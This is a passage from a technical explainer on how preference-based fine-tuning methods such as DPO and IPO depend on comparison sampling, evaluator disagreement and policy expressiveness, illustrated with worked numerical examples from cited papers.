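In the original running example, where A beats C 80% of the time, the reward gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 0.69. The differences in Borda score are both 0.156 if A, B and C are sampled equally. If their sampling shares are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the difference is 0.140 between A and B and 0.163 between B and C. At β = 0.1 and with equal reference probabilities, IPO makes A 4.7 times as likely as B under equal sampling and 4.1 times as likely under the unequal shares.

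This happens because equal reward gaps produce unequal changes in the probability of winning. Moving from B to A raises the win rate against B from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.167, but raises the win rate against C from 2/3 to 4/5, a gain of 0.133. Drawing C more often as the opponent therefore makes A's advantage over B look smaller. Both differences stay between 0.133 and 0.167 under any sampling distribution.

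The order of the responses also stays the same. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO, with equal reference probabilities, preserves the order under every sampling distribution if the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley–Terry model guarantees. Without that condition, they find several kinds of ranking failure:

- For any sampling distribution fixed in advance, there are choice probabilities for which the response that beats every other by majority doesn't come first. With equal sampling, suppose A beats B and C 58% of the time each, while B beats C 92% of the time. B has a Borda score of 0.61 and A only 0.55.
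- With the right choice probabilities, changing the sampling distribution can move the majority winner to any position except last.
- Some majority orders are out of reach for every sampling distribution. Suppose A beats B, C beats D and A beats D 55% of the time, A beats C and B beats D 70% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The majority order is A, B, C, D. But against any given rival, the win rates of B and D add up to more than those of A and C, so A can't outscore B while C outscores D.

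A trainer can remedy the first failure by drawing mostly the majority winner. Every other response then mostly faces a rival that it usually loses to, while the winner mostly faces itself and scores about one half, so the winner comes first. To do this deliberately, the trainer has to know the winner already or estimate it from earlier comparisons. Chen and colleagues argue that a good model will move the sampling in this direction anyway, because it generates better responses more often.

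These failures are stated for IPO, but they apply equally to DPO when the draws are independent and the policy is unrestricted, because DPO then also orders responses by Borda score.

### Evaluators with different preferences

Choices pooled from several people can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if each person follows it exactly. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of evaluators and three responses, here called X, Y and Z. The rewards are:

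| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |

In the pooled data, Y beats X 50.2% of the time. But X beats Z 57% of the time, and Y beats Z only 52% of the time. If the trainer draws X and Y equally often and Z makes up 2% of the draws, DPO ranks Y above X. The order reverses when Z's share passes about 3.7%, so at 4% DPO ranks X above Y, even though no one's preferences have changed.

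Such a small change can reverse the order because X and Y are almost tied, and near the switching point DPO would give them almost the same probability. The effect grows with Z's share. Under equal sampling, the Borda scores are 0.524 for X and 0.507 for Y. Halving every evaluator's sharpness reverses this order again, putting Y first. Sharpness would only rescale the fitted rewards if all evaluators agreed, but when they disagree it can also change the ranking.

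Y has a higher average reward than X, 5 against 4.5, regardless of how often the trainer shows Z. Pooled comparisons cannot reveal these averages.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the effect in real opinions, using surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four options between "very likely" and "not at all likely". The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and others (7%), and estimated each group's reward for each option from its answers. They then calculated the Borda scores that pairwise comparisons would produce.

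When the options were sampled equally, the third option ranked first, although every group ranked it second or third. Moving a fifth of the draws from some options to others put a different option first. The group-weighted average reward was highest for "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no stated leaning.

The researchers chose this question as an illustration, so their count across many questions is more informative. Among 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling distribution could alter the ranking in 306 (20%) and the top choice in 136 (9%). In half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the draws was enough. In the remaining 80% of all questions, no sampling distribution that kept all the options changed the ranking. These figures depend on the assumed choice model, because respondents picked one answer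 from a list rather than comparing pairs. Survey options about attitudes may also divide people more or less than two language model responses do.

### Sampling from the model being trained

Many trainers generate new responses with the current policy, ask evaluators to compare them and train again, so the policy affects which responses are compared next. Chen and colleagues study this loop for IPO using two settings. The first, λ, is the share of responses drawn from the current policy instead of a fixed source. The second, α, sets how closely the reference model follows the current policy, from keeping the original reference model at 0 to replacing it with the latest policy at 1.

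If the majority choices form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A policy that gives all three equal probability would reproduce itself. But if all new responses come from the current policy and the reference model stays fixed, any small departure from equal probabilities leads to lasting oscillation when β is below about 0.115. With α = 1, the oscillation occurs at any β if some responses come from the current policy.

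When the choices satisfy a strict form of strong stochastic transitivity, the loop instead concentrates the policy on the top response. With α = 1 and some sampling from the current policy, the top response's probability approaches 100%. At lower α, it stays below 100% but gets closer as λ/[β(1 − α)] rises. The penalty for moving away from the reference model does little to prevent this concentration if the reference model keeps moving in the same direction as the policy.

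Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. They took sets of four responses to the same prompt. For each pair in a set, they picked a quality at random and used the logistic curve to turn the difference in scores into a choice probability. This produced 118 sets with majority cycles and 4,924 that satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. They then applied the IPO formula for 3,000 rounds, starting from equal probabilities.

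Raising α or λ/β increased the average oscillation in the first group and concentrated the policy in the second, as the theory predicts. The oscillations varied widely between sets. The experiment iterates a formula and doesn't train a language model. Every cycle comes from judging different pairs on different qualities, since a single quality would have given Bradley–Terry probabilities. The results therefore support the account of what happens once a cycle exists, but don't show how often human evaluators produce one.

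### Policies that cannot express the reward

So far we have assumed that the policy can give each response any probability. A real language model can't do this, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all its responses. Gopalan and colleagues show that this limit makes DPO's result depend on how many times each pair was compared, even when evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and the data are unlimited. DPO then projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express.

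Their example has three responses, here called U, V and W, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives them equal probabilities. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1.

A positive θ raises U and lowers V, a negative θ does the opposite, and W always lies between them. DPO can therefore express only the rewards βθ, −βθ and 0 for U, V and W, and no θ makes the gaps between these rewards match the gaps between the true rewards.

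Comparisons of different pairs pull θ in opposite directions. Evaluators prefer U to W, which calls for a positive θ. They prefer V to both U and W, which calls for a negative one. The number of comparisons of each pair decides the outcome:

| Comparisons (U–V, V–W, U–W) | θ | Policy (U, V, W) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
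| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |

With unbalanced counts, the best response becomes the least likely and the policy is worse than before training. If U–V and V–W are compared equally often, θ changes sign when U–W makes up about 65% of all comparisons. Training for longer or collecting more data in the same proportions would not help.

The cycle test cannot detect this problem because the choices satisfy the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but comparing predictions with results pair by pair reveals it. In the last row, DPO predicts that U beats V 69% of the time, but U wins only 27%.

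Training a separate reward model avoids the problem in this example if that model is flexible enough to learn the rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy then changes only if that raises the penalised reward, so the average reward cannot fall below its starting value. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modification of DPO with the same aim. It adds an adjustable offset to the reward of each response in the training data, and restricts the offsets to changes that would not affect the policy chosen by reward-based training. The offsets account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. In the example, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 1.20 with either set of counts. Its theory relies on an approximation that is accurate when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model.

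They also compared DPO and AuxDPO on Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they trained on UltraFeedback and evaluated on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected responses. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro, its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, accuracy was 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

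Gopalan and colleagues then varied how much of each model they trained, from a small set of added weights or the last layer up to the whole network, running each setting 20 times. Accuracy generally rose with the share of parameters trained, with little further gain beyond 75%. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when few parameters were trainable, as expected if it corrects for a limited policy class.

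These experiments did not vary how often each pair was compared, so they test sensitivity to sampling only indirectly. AuxDPO also adds two variables for every training comparison, and these might help for other reasons, such as absorbing mislabelled pairs. The three-response example remains the clearest evidence that changing how often each pair is compared can reverse a result.

### Reweighting the pairs and refitting

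A trainer can check for this dependence without collecting new data by changing the weight of each pair in the loss, fitting the model again and seeing which conclusions change.

1. *Group the comparisons.* With many comparisons of each pair, every pair can be its own group. In most language model datasets each pair appears once, so the trainer has to use broader groups, such as which models wrote the two responses, how much they differ in length, or how similar they are.
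2. *Choose other plausible shares.* One alternative might give every group the same share, and another might match the responses that the finished policy generates. Each comparison's loss is then multiplied by its group's new share divided by its old one. Going from the 100, 800 and 800 comparisons above to equal shares means a weight of 5.67 for A–B and 0.71 for the other two pairs.
3. *Refit with everything else unchanged.* This includes the reference model, β, the learning rate and the length of training.
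4. *Compare the results on a fixed set of prompts.* The trainer should look at the reward gaps, the order of the responses and the policy's probabilities, since one can change while another stays the same.
5. *Measure the noise.* Resampling the comparisons many times, and running both fits on each resample, shows how much the difference between them would vary by chance. For a language model, this may have to be a few repeated runs.

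The weights must depend on which responses evaluators saw, not on which one won, because weighting by the winner changes the preferences in the data rather than the sampling. For example, if A beats B 2/3 of the time and the trainer doubles the weight of A's wins, A will appear to win 4/5 of the time.

Large weights also make the estimates noisier. In the example in step 2, the 1,700 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 720 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size. A few rare pairs with very large weights could make almost any result appear to change.

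If a result changes by more than the noise, a second fit can help find the reason. The trainer fits a separate reward to each response in a small set with many comparisons. If these rewards also change when the weights change, the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for those choices. If they stay the same while the trained policy changes, the policy class is probably too limited. In the example with U, V and W, the separate rewards would be 1, 2 and 0 under both sets of counts, while θ would change sign. For IPO, some change in the probabilities is normal even under the Bradley–Terry model, so a change in their order is the better warning sign.

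A result that stays the same when the pairs are reweighted has passed only a limited test. If the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B and B with C, the Bradley–Terry model fits them exactly even if it is wrong, so reweighting has no effect. Reweighting also can't show what would happen with responses that aren't in the dataset.

Reweighting pairs also doesn't reproduce the effect of changing how a project creates its winners and losers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) considers datasets in which winners and losers are drawn independently from two separate distributions. If β = 1 and the losers come from the reference model, the DPO solution is exactly the distribution of the winners. In the paper's experiments, better winners consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the losers made little difference. The Bradley–Terry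 model fits any dataset of this kind perfectly, so if the policy is flexible enough, reweighting the pairs would not change it, but drawing the winners from another source could change it completely.

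## Recovering the spread of preferences among evaluators

When no single reward fits the choices, it may be because evaluators want different things. A trainer might then try to learn how many people favour each response and whether people who like one response also tend to like another. This would help the trainer predict what a particular user wants, or avoid a response that a large minority dislikes. Pooled data usually can't provide this information, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

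### Two populations with the same comparisons

Suppose each evaluator ranks A, B and C and always chooses according to that ranking. In a mixed population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In a polarised population, half the evaluators prefer A to B and B to C, and the other half have the reverse ranking.

| | Mixed population | Polarised population |
|---|---|---|
| Result for every pair | 50–50 | 50–50 |
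| Share whose favourite is B | 1/3 | 0 |
| Share who put B last | 1/3 | 0 |

A policy that always gives B would be a compromise in the polarised population, where it is everyone's second choice. In the mixed population it would give a third of people their least preferred response.

The two populations produce the same comparisons because, in each, every order is as common as its reverse. Two people with reverse orders disagree about every pair, so each population splits evenly on every pair. This is true for any number of responses.

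Pairwise comparisons provide too few numbers to determine what share of evaluators holds each preference order. Three responses can be ranked in six orders. The shares must add up to one, which leaves five unknowns, but the three pairs provide only three numbers. With five responses, there are 119 unknowns and ten pairs.

The running example has the same difficulty. If its probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5 came from people who each had a fixed ranking of the options, B could be the favourite of 13% to 33% of them, and A of 47% to 67%. The Bradley–Terry model with independent Gumbel terms gives 29% for B and 57% for A. It gives single numbers instead of ranges because it assumes independence, which pairwise data cannot test.

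### When a distribution over orders exists and when it is unique

In the random utility models of earlier sections, the random terms for different responses were independent. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that if these terms can be correlated, the model is equivalent to a probability distribution over rankings of the responses. Lin (2026) notes in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that this distribution can describe either a population or one person whose preferences change from moment to moment.

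Some choice data can't come from any population of evaluators with fixed preference orders. Someone with a fixed order can produce at most two of the three results "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the probabilities of these results across such a population can't add up to more than 2. If each probability is 60%, the majority preferences form a cycle, but every evaluator could still have a fixed order. If each is 70%, the sum is 2.1, which no such population could produce.

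Jean-Claude Falmagne found the full condition in 1978 for data that include choices from larger sets, and Salvador Barberá and Prasanta Pattanaik brought it to economists' attention in 1986. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020) describes it as a requirement that certain combinations of choice probabilities, called Block–Marschak polynomials, are never negative. One of them for three responses is

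P(B beats C) − P(B is chosen from A, B and C).

With three responses, A, B and C, the share of evaluators who rank them in that order equals the share who choose B over C minus the share who choose B from all three. This is because anyone who prefers B to C but doesn't choose B from all three must rank A first. Similar differences give the shares of the other five orders, so the distribution of rankings is unique if evaluators choose both from pairs and from the full set.

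With four responses, it may not be unique even if evaluators choose from every possible set. The standard example comes from work by Peter Fishburn in 1998:

- *Linked tastes.* Half the population has the order A, B, C, D, and half has B, A, D, C.
- *Crossed tastes.* Half has the order A, B, D, C, and half has B, A, C, D.

In both populations, evaluators split evenly between A and B when both are available, all choose that one when only one of the two is available, and split evenly between C and D when those are the only options. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, which a trainer would need to know to predict one choice from another.

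*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) gives a general test based on this kind of overlap. In the example, both orders in each population put A and B above C and D, so swapping their lower halves changes the population without changing any choice. The paper also proves that the data identify which orders are present only if they identify the shares of those orders. A trainer who can't recover the shares therefore can't list the types of evaluator either, even though that seems easier.

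Assuming that some orders never occur can restore uniqueness. However, *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2025) shows that the fraction of orders an identified model can allow quickly approaches zero as the number of alternatives grows. Without some other structure, a trainer with many alternatives would have to rule out almost every order in advance.

### Correlated normal rewards

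Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study a model with more structure. Each evaluator's rewards for all the responses are a single draw from a multivariate normal distribution, and the evaluator picks the response with the highest reward. The means describe average preferences. The covariances describe how much people differ and whether those who like one response tend to like another. For two responses,

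P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / σ(A, B)),

where Φ is the normal curve, μ is the mean reward and σ(A, B) is the standard deviation, across evaluators, of the difference between their rewards for A and B.

Comparisons of each pair determine only the ratio of the average gap to this standard deviation, just as comparisons could not separate a reward gap from sharpness. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances fit any set of pairwise probabilities the model can produce.

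Their proof changes the means slightly and then adjusts the standard deviation for each pair to keep its ratio the same. If the changes are small enough, the new covariances are still valid. (Responses with equal means need a separate argument, because they split 50–50 whatever the standard deviation.) Here are two models that fit the running example exactly:

| | Close agreement on scale | Wider disagreement about C |
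|---|---|---|
| Average gap, A–B and B–C | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Standard deviation, A–B, B–C and A–C | 2.32, 2.32 and 2.38 | 2.32, 4.64 and 3.57 |
| Share whose favourite is B | 28% | 31% |

The models differ in the relative size of the average gaps they imply, as well as in the spread, so the choice between them matters even to someone who wants only the mean.

If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the covariances are, so the comparisons contain no information about them. B could be the favourite of almost half the evaluators, or of almost nobody if people's rewards for A and C were nearly opposite and B fell in between, as in the polarised population.

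#### Best-of-three choices

Asking evaluators to pick the best of three responses solves the problem in this model. Combining these picks with pairwise choices, using the subtraction described above, gives the share of evaluators who rank the responses in each order. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these shares identify all the means and covariances, except for the level and unit of reward and any amount that an evaluator adds equally to every response.

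The case of three responses, A, B and C, illustrates why. Subtracting each evaluator's average reward from that person's three rewards places each evaluator at a point on a plane. Three lines through the origin mark ties between A and B, B and C, and A and C, dividing the plane into six wedges, one for each preference order. Pairwise data give the number of points on each side of each line, while three-way data give the number in each wedge.

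The proof stretches the plane so that the cloud of points becomes circular. The pairwise probabilities then give the distance from the centre of the cloud to each line. With those distances fixed, the share of points in a wedge increases with the angle between its sides, so the share determines the angle. The angles determine how much the plane was stretched in each direction, and so the original covariances. With more than three responses, two sets of three that share a pair must give the same standard deviation for that pair, which puts the results for all the sets on a common scale.

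The amount of data needed is roughly proportional to n²/ε², where n is the number of responses and ε is the permitted error in each mean and covariance. The researchers prove that no method can improve much on the dependence on either n or ε. The sample size their guarantee requires also depends on the share of people who hold the rarest order of any three responses. Halving this share multiplies the required sample size by about 17 million. This is a worst-case bound, and real problems may need far less data, but rare orders do make estimation harder, because if hardly anyone ranks C above A, few choices show how tastes for C vary.

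#### Tests on simulated and real preferences

Each test in the experiments used six items that one person had ranked or rated. The model received that person's order of four items and predicted the order of the other two. A model that has learned which preferences tend to occur together can use the first four items to make a better prediction.

With simulated rewards that had equal means and random correlations, the normal model was right 67% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices and 51% when trained on pairs. A standard logit model was right 50% of the time. When the rewards were uncorrelated, fitting the normal model to pairs still produced nonzero correlations. When they were correlated, some of the estimates from pairs changed with the starting values of the fit. If estimates change in this way while the fit to the choices stays equally good, this suggests that the data do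 not identify them.

The real datasets covered sushi, jokes and films. On Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings, the best-of-three and logit models both reached 61% accuracy, while the pairwise normal model reached 56%. On a dataset in which everyone ranked the same kinds of sushi, the best-of-three model reached 68%, the logit model 66% and the pairwise normal model 65%. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the modest gain over the logit model to strong average preferences in these datasets. None of the datasets contained language model responses, so the experiments don't show how much correlations would improve accuracy there.

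Correlations had a clearer effect on the choice of menu. When limited to two kinds of sushi, the logit model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the pair with the highest average appeal of those considered. The best-of-three model replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides people but appeals to many who don't like tuna. More people then found their favourite on the menu. Choosing which two drafts to offer a user is a similar problem.

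### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

Instead of letting preferences vary continuously, a trainer could assume that there are a few types of evaluator, each following the Bradley–Terry model with its own rewards. If a share w of evaluators belongs to type 1 and the rest to type 2, then

P(A beats B) = w × σ(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + (1 − w) × σ(r₂(A) − r₂(B)),

where σ is now the logistic curve. Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures as appealing in practice but "notoriously difficult to analyze".

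*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a family of examples in which two mixtures cannot be distinguished using pairwise data. The table shows one case, with equal numbers of each type of evaluator. Each type's entries are its exponentiated rewards for A, B and C.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Share choosing C from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people like A and B | 3, 3, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1 | 37% |
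| Different people like A and B | 3, 1/3, 1 | 1/3, 3, 1 | 23% |

Every pair splits 50–50 in both mixtures. Adding more responses like C wouldn't help, since they would also split 50–50 with everything.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that examples like this exist for any mixture of two or more types when the data consist of pairs. (The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings by repeatedly choosing the best remaining response.) Rankings of three responses separate the two mixtures in the table, but other pairs of mixtures still give identical results. Rankings of four responses are enough to identify every two-type mixture, apart from which type is listed first.

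#### Generic identification

The failures might be rare enough to ignore. Zhang and colleagues prove that with at least five responses, pairwise probabilities identify a two-type mixture for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, a property called generic identification. If the rewards and shares were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of a failure would be zero.

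Recovering the reward gaps of two evaluator types, and the share of evaluators in each, takes at least five responses. With five responses, there are ten pairs and nine unknowns, because each type has four reward gaps and the share of one type determines the other. With four responses, there are only six pairs for seven unknowns.

The proof turns the pairwise probabilities into a system of polynomial equations. A result from algebraic geometry shows that if the system has only the expected solutions at one suitable set of parameter values, the same is true for almost all values. Zhang and colleagues found such a set and checked it with algebra software. Each response after the fifth adds only two unknowns, and the linear equations they satisfy generally have one solution.

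Generic identification shows that pairwise data can sometimes recover the spread of preferences. With unlimited data and two clearly different, lopsided groups, a trainer could recover both. Generic identification helps much less with finite data, because mixtures close to an unidentified one are nearly impossible to distinguish. If we add two more responses like C to the first mixture in the table and shift every reward by up to 0.01, almost every such shift produces an identified mixture, but every pair still splits within half a percentage point of 50–50. Sampling error would be about as large even with 10,000 comparisons of each pair.

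Zhang and colleagues treat the exact failures as special cases that practitioners might reasonably assume do not arise. Exact symmetry is unlikely, but near-symmetry is plausible wherever two groups of similar size want opposite things, and a trainer is especially likely to want a mixture model in those cases. Two types with almost the same rewards are also hard to separate because they look like a single type.

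The theorem also assumes exactly two types, each with logistic noise of known sharpness. Five responses give only one more pair than there are unknowns, so the data provide almost no test of these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues leave open the case of more than two types. With three types, it takes at least seven responses for there to be as many pairs as unknowns. Most language model datasets don't include every pairing of even five responses to the same prompt, so a mixture fitted to them depends heavily on how the trainer's network connects different prompts.

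Complete rankings are much more informative than pooled pairs because they show which preferences occur together in the same person, which pooled pairs cannot. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) shows that rankings of ten responses generically identify mixtures of up to 24 types of evaluator. Repeated labels from one person can provide similar information.

### Using features of the responses

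Econometricians have recovered distributions of preferences from pairwise choices by using the features of the options. In a random-coefficient model, each person's reward is a weighted sum of observed features, and the weights vary between people. Suppose the reward is

accuracy + w × caution,

where everyone values accuracy but w differs from person to person. A response with one more unit of caution and t fewer units of accuracy wins an evaluator's vote if that person's w is greater than t. If 70% choose it when t = 1 and 20% when t = 2, then half of the evaluators have a w between 1 and 2. Varying t over the whole range traces out the full distribution of w.

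The method extends to several features. Comparisons that trade accuracy against every possible mix of the other features reveal the distribution of every linear combination of the weights. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the weights, including which tastes occur together. Lin uses this argument to give a short proof of Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2006 theorem about choices between lotteries. Prize probabilities replace features, and comparisons of one fixed lottery with others are enough.

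This is consistent with the two-population example because evaluators there compared three isolated responses, and an order for A, B and C implied nothing about other responses. The weights here connect a person's choices across a continuous range of responses, so a small change in the features shows which evaluators are close to switching.

#### An agreed feature and a wide range

The argument needs at least one feature that everyone values in the same direction. Without it, a population could contain each set of weights as often as its opposite, and every pair would split 50–50 whatever its features, just as reverse orders cancelled out earlier. In consumer research, this feature is often price, because people prefer to pay less for the same product. Accuracy is perhaps the nearest equivalent for language model responses, but evaluators can reward it only when they notice it.

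Hidehiko Ichimura and Scott Thompson proved an early identification result of this kind in 1998, and Eric Gautier and Yuichi Kitamura developed another approach in 2013. Both require wide variation in the features and a condition that rules out opposite sets of weights. In 2012 Jeremy Fox and colleagues showed that small variation in the features can be enough in random-coefficient logit models, where the trainer knows the distribution of the remaining noise.

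Wide but limited variation in the responses can leave part of the spread of preferences unidentified. If no response in the example sacrifices more than two units of accuracy for one unit of caution, the comparisons show that 20% of evaluators have a w above 2, but not whether their w is 3 or 30. *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (2024) finds a stronger form of this problem when estimating the chance that people consider an option at all. As long as the variation is bounded, the identified set for that chance can't shrink below a certain width, however large the bound. It becomes a single point only when the variation is unlimited.

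#### Separating disagreement from noise

So far the evaluators in this example have made no errors. If they can make errors, the same 70% and 20% could come from people who all have the same weight. For instance, if everyone has w = 1.38 and chooses with logistic noise and a sharpness of 2.23, the percentages are still 70% and 20%.

A trainer can distinguish disagreement from error by making the differences between responses larger. Suppose a response with one more unit of caution and one less unit of accuracy than the other gets 70% of the votes, and the trainer doubles both differences. If people disagree and make no errors, the response still gets 70%, because everyone's reward gap has doubled and nobody's has changed sign. If everyone has the same weight but makes errors, its share rises to 84%, because the larger gap makes the choice easier. If people both disagree and make errors, the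 trainer would need a wider range of differences and an assumption about how noise changes with them.

#### Whether response features are good enough

Language model trainers have an advantage over economists who study shoppers or commuters, because trainers can produce responses with the features they want. They can shorten an answer, add a warning or remove a source, then ask evaluators to compare the versions. Tone and honesty are harder to measure and vary than length or the number of warnings, and editing one feature often changes another. If the trainer leaves out something evaluators care about, such as whether an answer sounds condescending, the trainer may mistake disagreement about it for disagreement about the measured features.

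The numbers that a network uses to represent text could serve as a richer set of features, but there may be thousands of them, and the trainer usually can't vary one at a time or know which direction of change everyone would prefer. The distribution of weights over thousands of features is also far harder to estimate than the distribution of a single w.

The weighted sum itself may be wrong, since a warning might be valuable in a medical answer and annoying in a short story. But if the model allows more flexible preferences, the data may no longer identify their distribution, and it is hard to predict when this will happen. Lin finds that the distribution remains unique when people also differ in how strongly they dislike disappointing outcomes. Under weighted expected utility, another modest extension, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. A trainer who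 adds interactions between features would therefore need a new proof that the data still identify the distribution, even if the model has only a few more parameters.

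## Recovering the average preference of evaluators who disagree

A trainer who has to serve everyone with one policy may need only the average reward of each response over people, not the whole distribution of preferences. But pooled comparisons don't identify the average either. Even with unlimited data, a population that a response benefits on average can make the same choices as one that it harms on average.

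### Average reward and its rivals

One argument for the average comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about ranking gambles on behalf of a group, cited in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026). If the ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility and treats two gambles as equal whenever every member is indifferent between them, it must follow a weighted sum of the members' rewards, which amounts to the average when the weights are equal.

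Shirali and colleagues add an argument from identification. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change that person's choices, just as with a single shared reward. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards rank responses the same way after every such change. Suppose response A gives two people rewards of 4 and 1, and response B gives each of them 2. A rule that maximises the lower reward picks B. If we add 5 to both of the second person's rewards, the lower reward is 4 under A and 2 under B, so the rule picks A. The average favours A by 0.5 both before and after the change.

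Shirali and colleagues still regard the choice of rule as a social and policy question. A policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Where it is doubtful that people have rewards at all, the target might have to be defined in terms of choice probabilities.

Majority rules are targets of that kind. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, want any response that beats every other by majority to rank first, a property called Condorcet consistency. Standard reward fitting can violate it, as in the earlier example where B ranked first although A beat both B and C 58% of the time. If the trainer replaces the labels for each pair with the majority's choice, the fit ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, and A ranks first.

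Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary datasets already have this property, because each pair usually has only one label. However, the response that wins on single labels may not be the one that most people prefer. If a different evaluator labels each pair, a response that 58% of people prefer to each of two rivals wins both comparisons only 34% of the time.

An equilibrium rule, Nash learning from human feedback, also works without rewards. The goal is a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, that policy gives each response a third of the time.

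Pooled data identify the results of both rules because each choice counts as one vote, however strong the preference behind it. This is a practical advantage, but it is a sufficient reason to use either rule only for someone who thinks the strength of a preference shouldn't count.

### Opposite averages behind the same comparisons

Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from a response and 30% lose 10, compared with an alternative worth 0 to everyone. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness of one, the response wins

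0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−10) = 51.2%

of comparisons, where σ is the logistic curve. Its average reward is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Two very different populations would produce the same data. The last column of the table shows how often the policy with the best penalised average reward would give the response, with equal reference probabilities and β = 1.

| Population | Win rate | Average reward | Best policy gives the response |
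|---|---|---|---|
| 70% gain 1, 30% lose 10 | 51.2% | −2.3 | 9% |
| Everyone gains 0.047 | 51.2% | +0.047 | 51% |
| 30% gain 10, 70% lose 0.835 | 51.2% | +2.4 | 92% |

A standard fit returns a reward gap of 0.047 in all three cases, and the resulting policy gives the response 51% of the time. In the first population, this policy has an average reward of −1.18, compared with −0.21 for the best policy.

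This happens because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. If the minority lost 100 instead of 10, the average would fall to −29.3, but the win rate would change by less than 0.002 percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that there is no limit to the harm a standard fit can do.

Knowing who made each choice would separate these three populations but wouldn't determine the average. Suppose the 30% lose only 1 and are ten times as sharp as everyone else. They would make the same choices as people who lose 10, but the average reward would be +0.4. Any average over people therefore depends on an assumption about their relative sharpness.

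### The general result

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of evaluator, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward from pooled comparisons. The result holds for any continuous link function, even if the algorithm only has to produce the right ranking slightly more often than a random guess would. It also holds for any number of comparisons, provided the number doesn't depend on how preferences vary around the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for two responses and evaluators who make no errors, and Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang had extended it to the Bradley–Terry model.

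The simplest of the three proofs takes any population, multiplies its rewards by a number γ, and adds indifferent people until only one person in γ comes from the original population. The average reward of every response stays the same, but most labels become coin tosses. Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 1, so A wins 73% of the time. With γ = 100, 1% of people prefer A by 100 and the rest don't care. The average gap is still 1, but A wins only 50.5% of the time. For any fixed number of comparisons, a large enough γ makes the data look like coin tosses, whichever ranking is correct. An algorithm given the same data in every case cannot beat chance in all of them.

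In that construction, enough extra comparisons would reveal A's small lead. Another proof uses populations that could not be told apart with any amount of data. Half of the evaluators choose A over B with probability 2/3 + τ, and the other half with probability 2/3 − τ. A wins 2/3 of the time for every τ, as in the running example, but the average gap changes with τ. It is 0.69 when τ = 0 and 1.41 when τ = 0.3, and it grows without limit as τ approaches 1/3.

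Knowing how much people disagree would allow a partial correction, because the pooled win rate depends approximately on the average reward gap and the variance of that gap across people. But Shirali and colleagues show that, in general, no estimator that minimises an average loss over pooled records can recover the variance either. The trainer would need extra information, such as which choices came from the same person.

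### When the middling summary wins

Pooling can also favour a response that nobody strongly wants. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups who read summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
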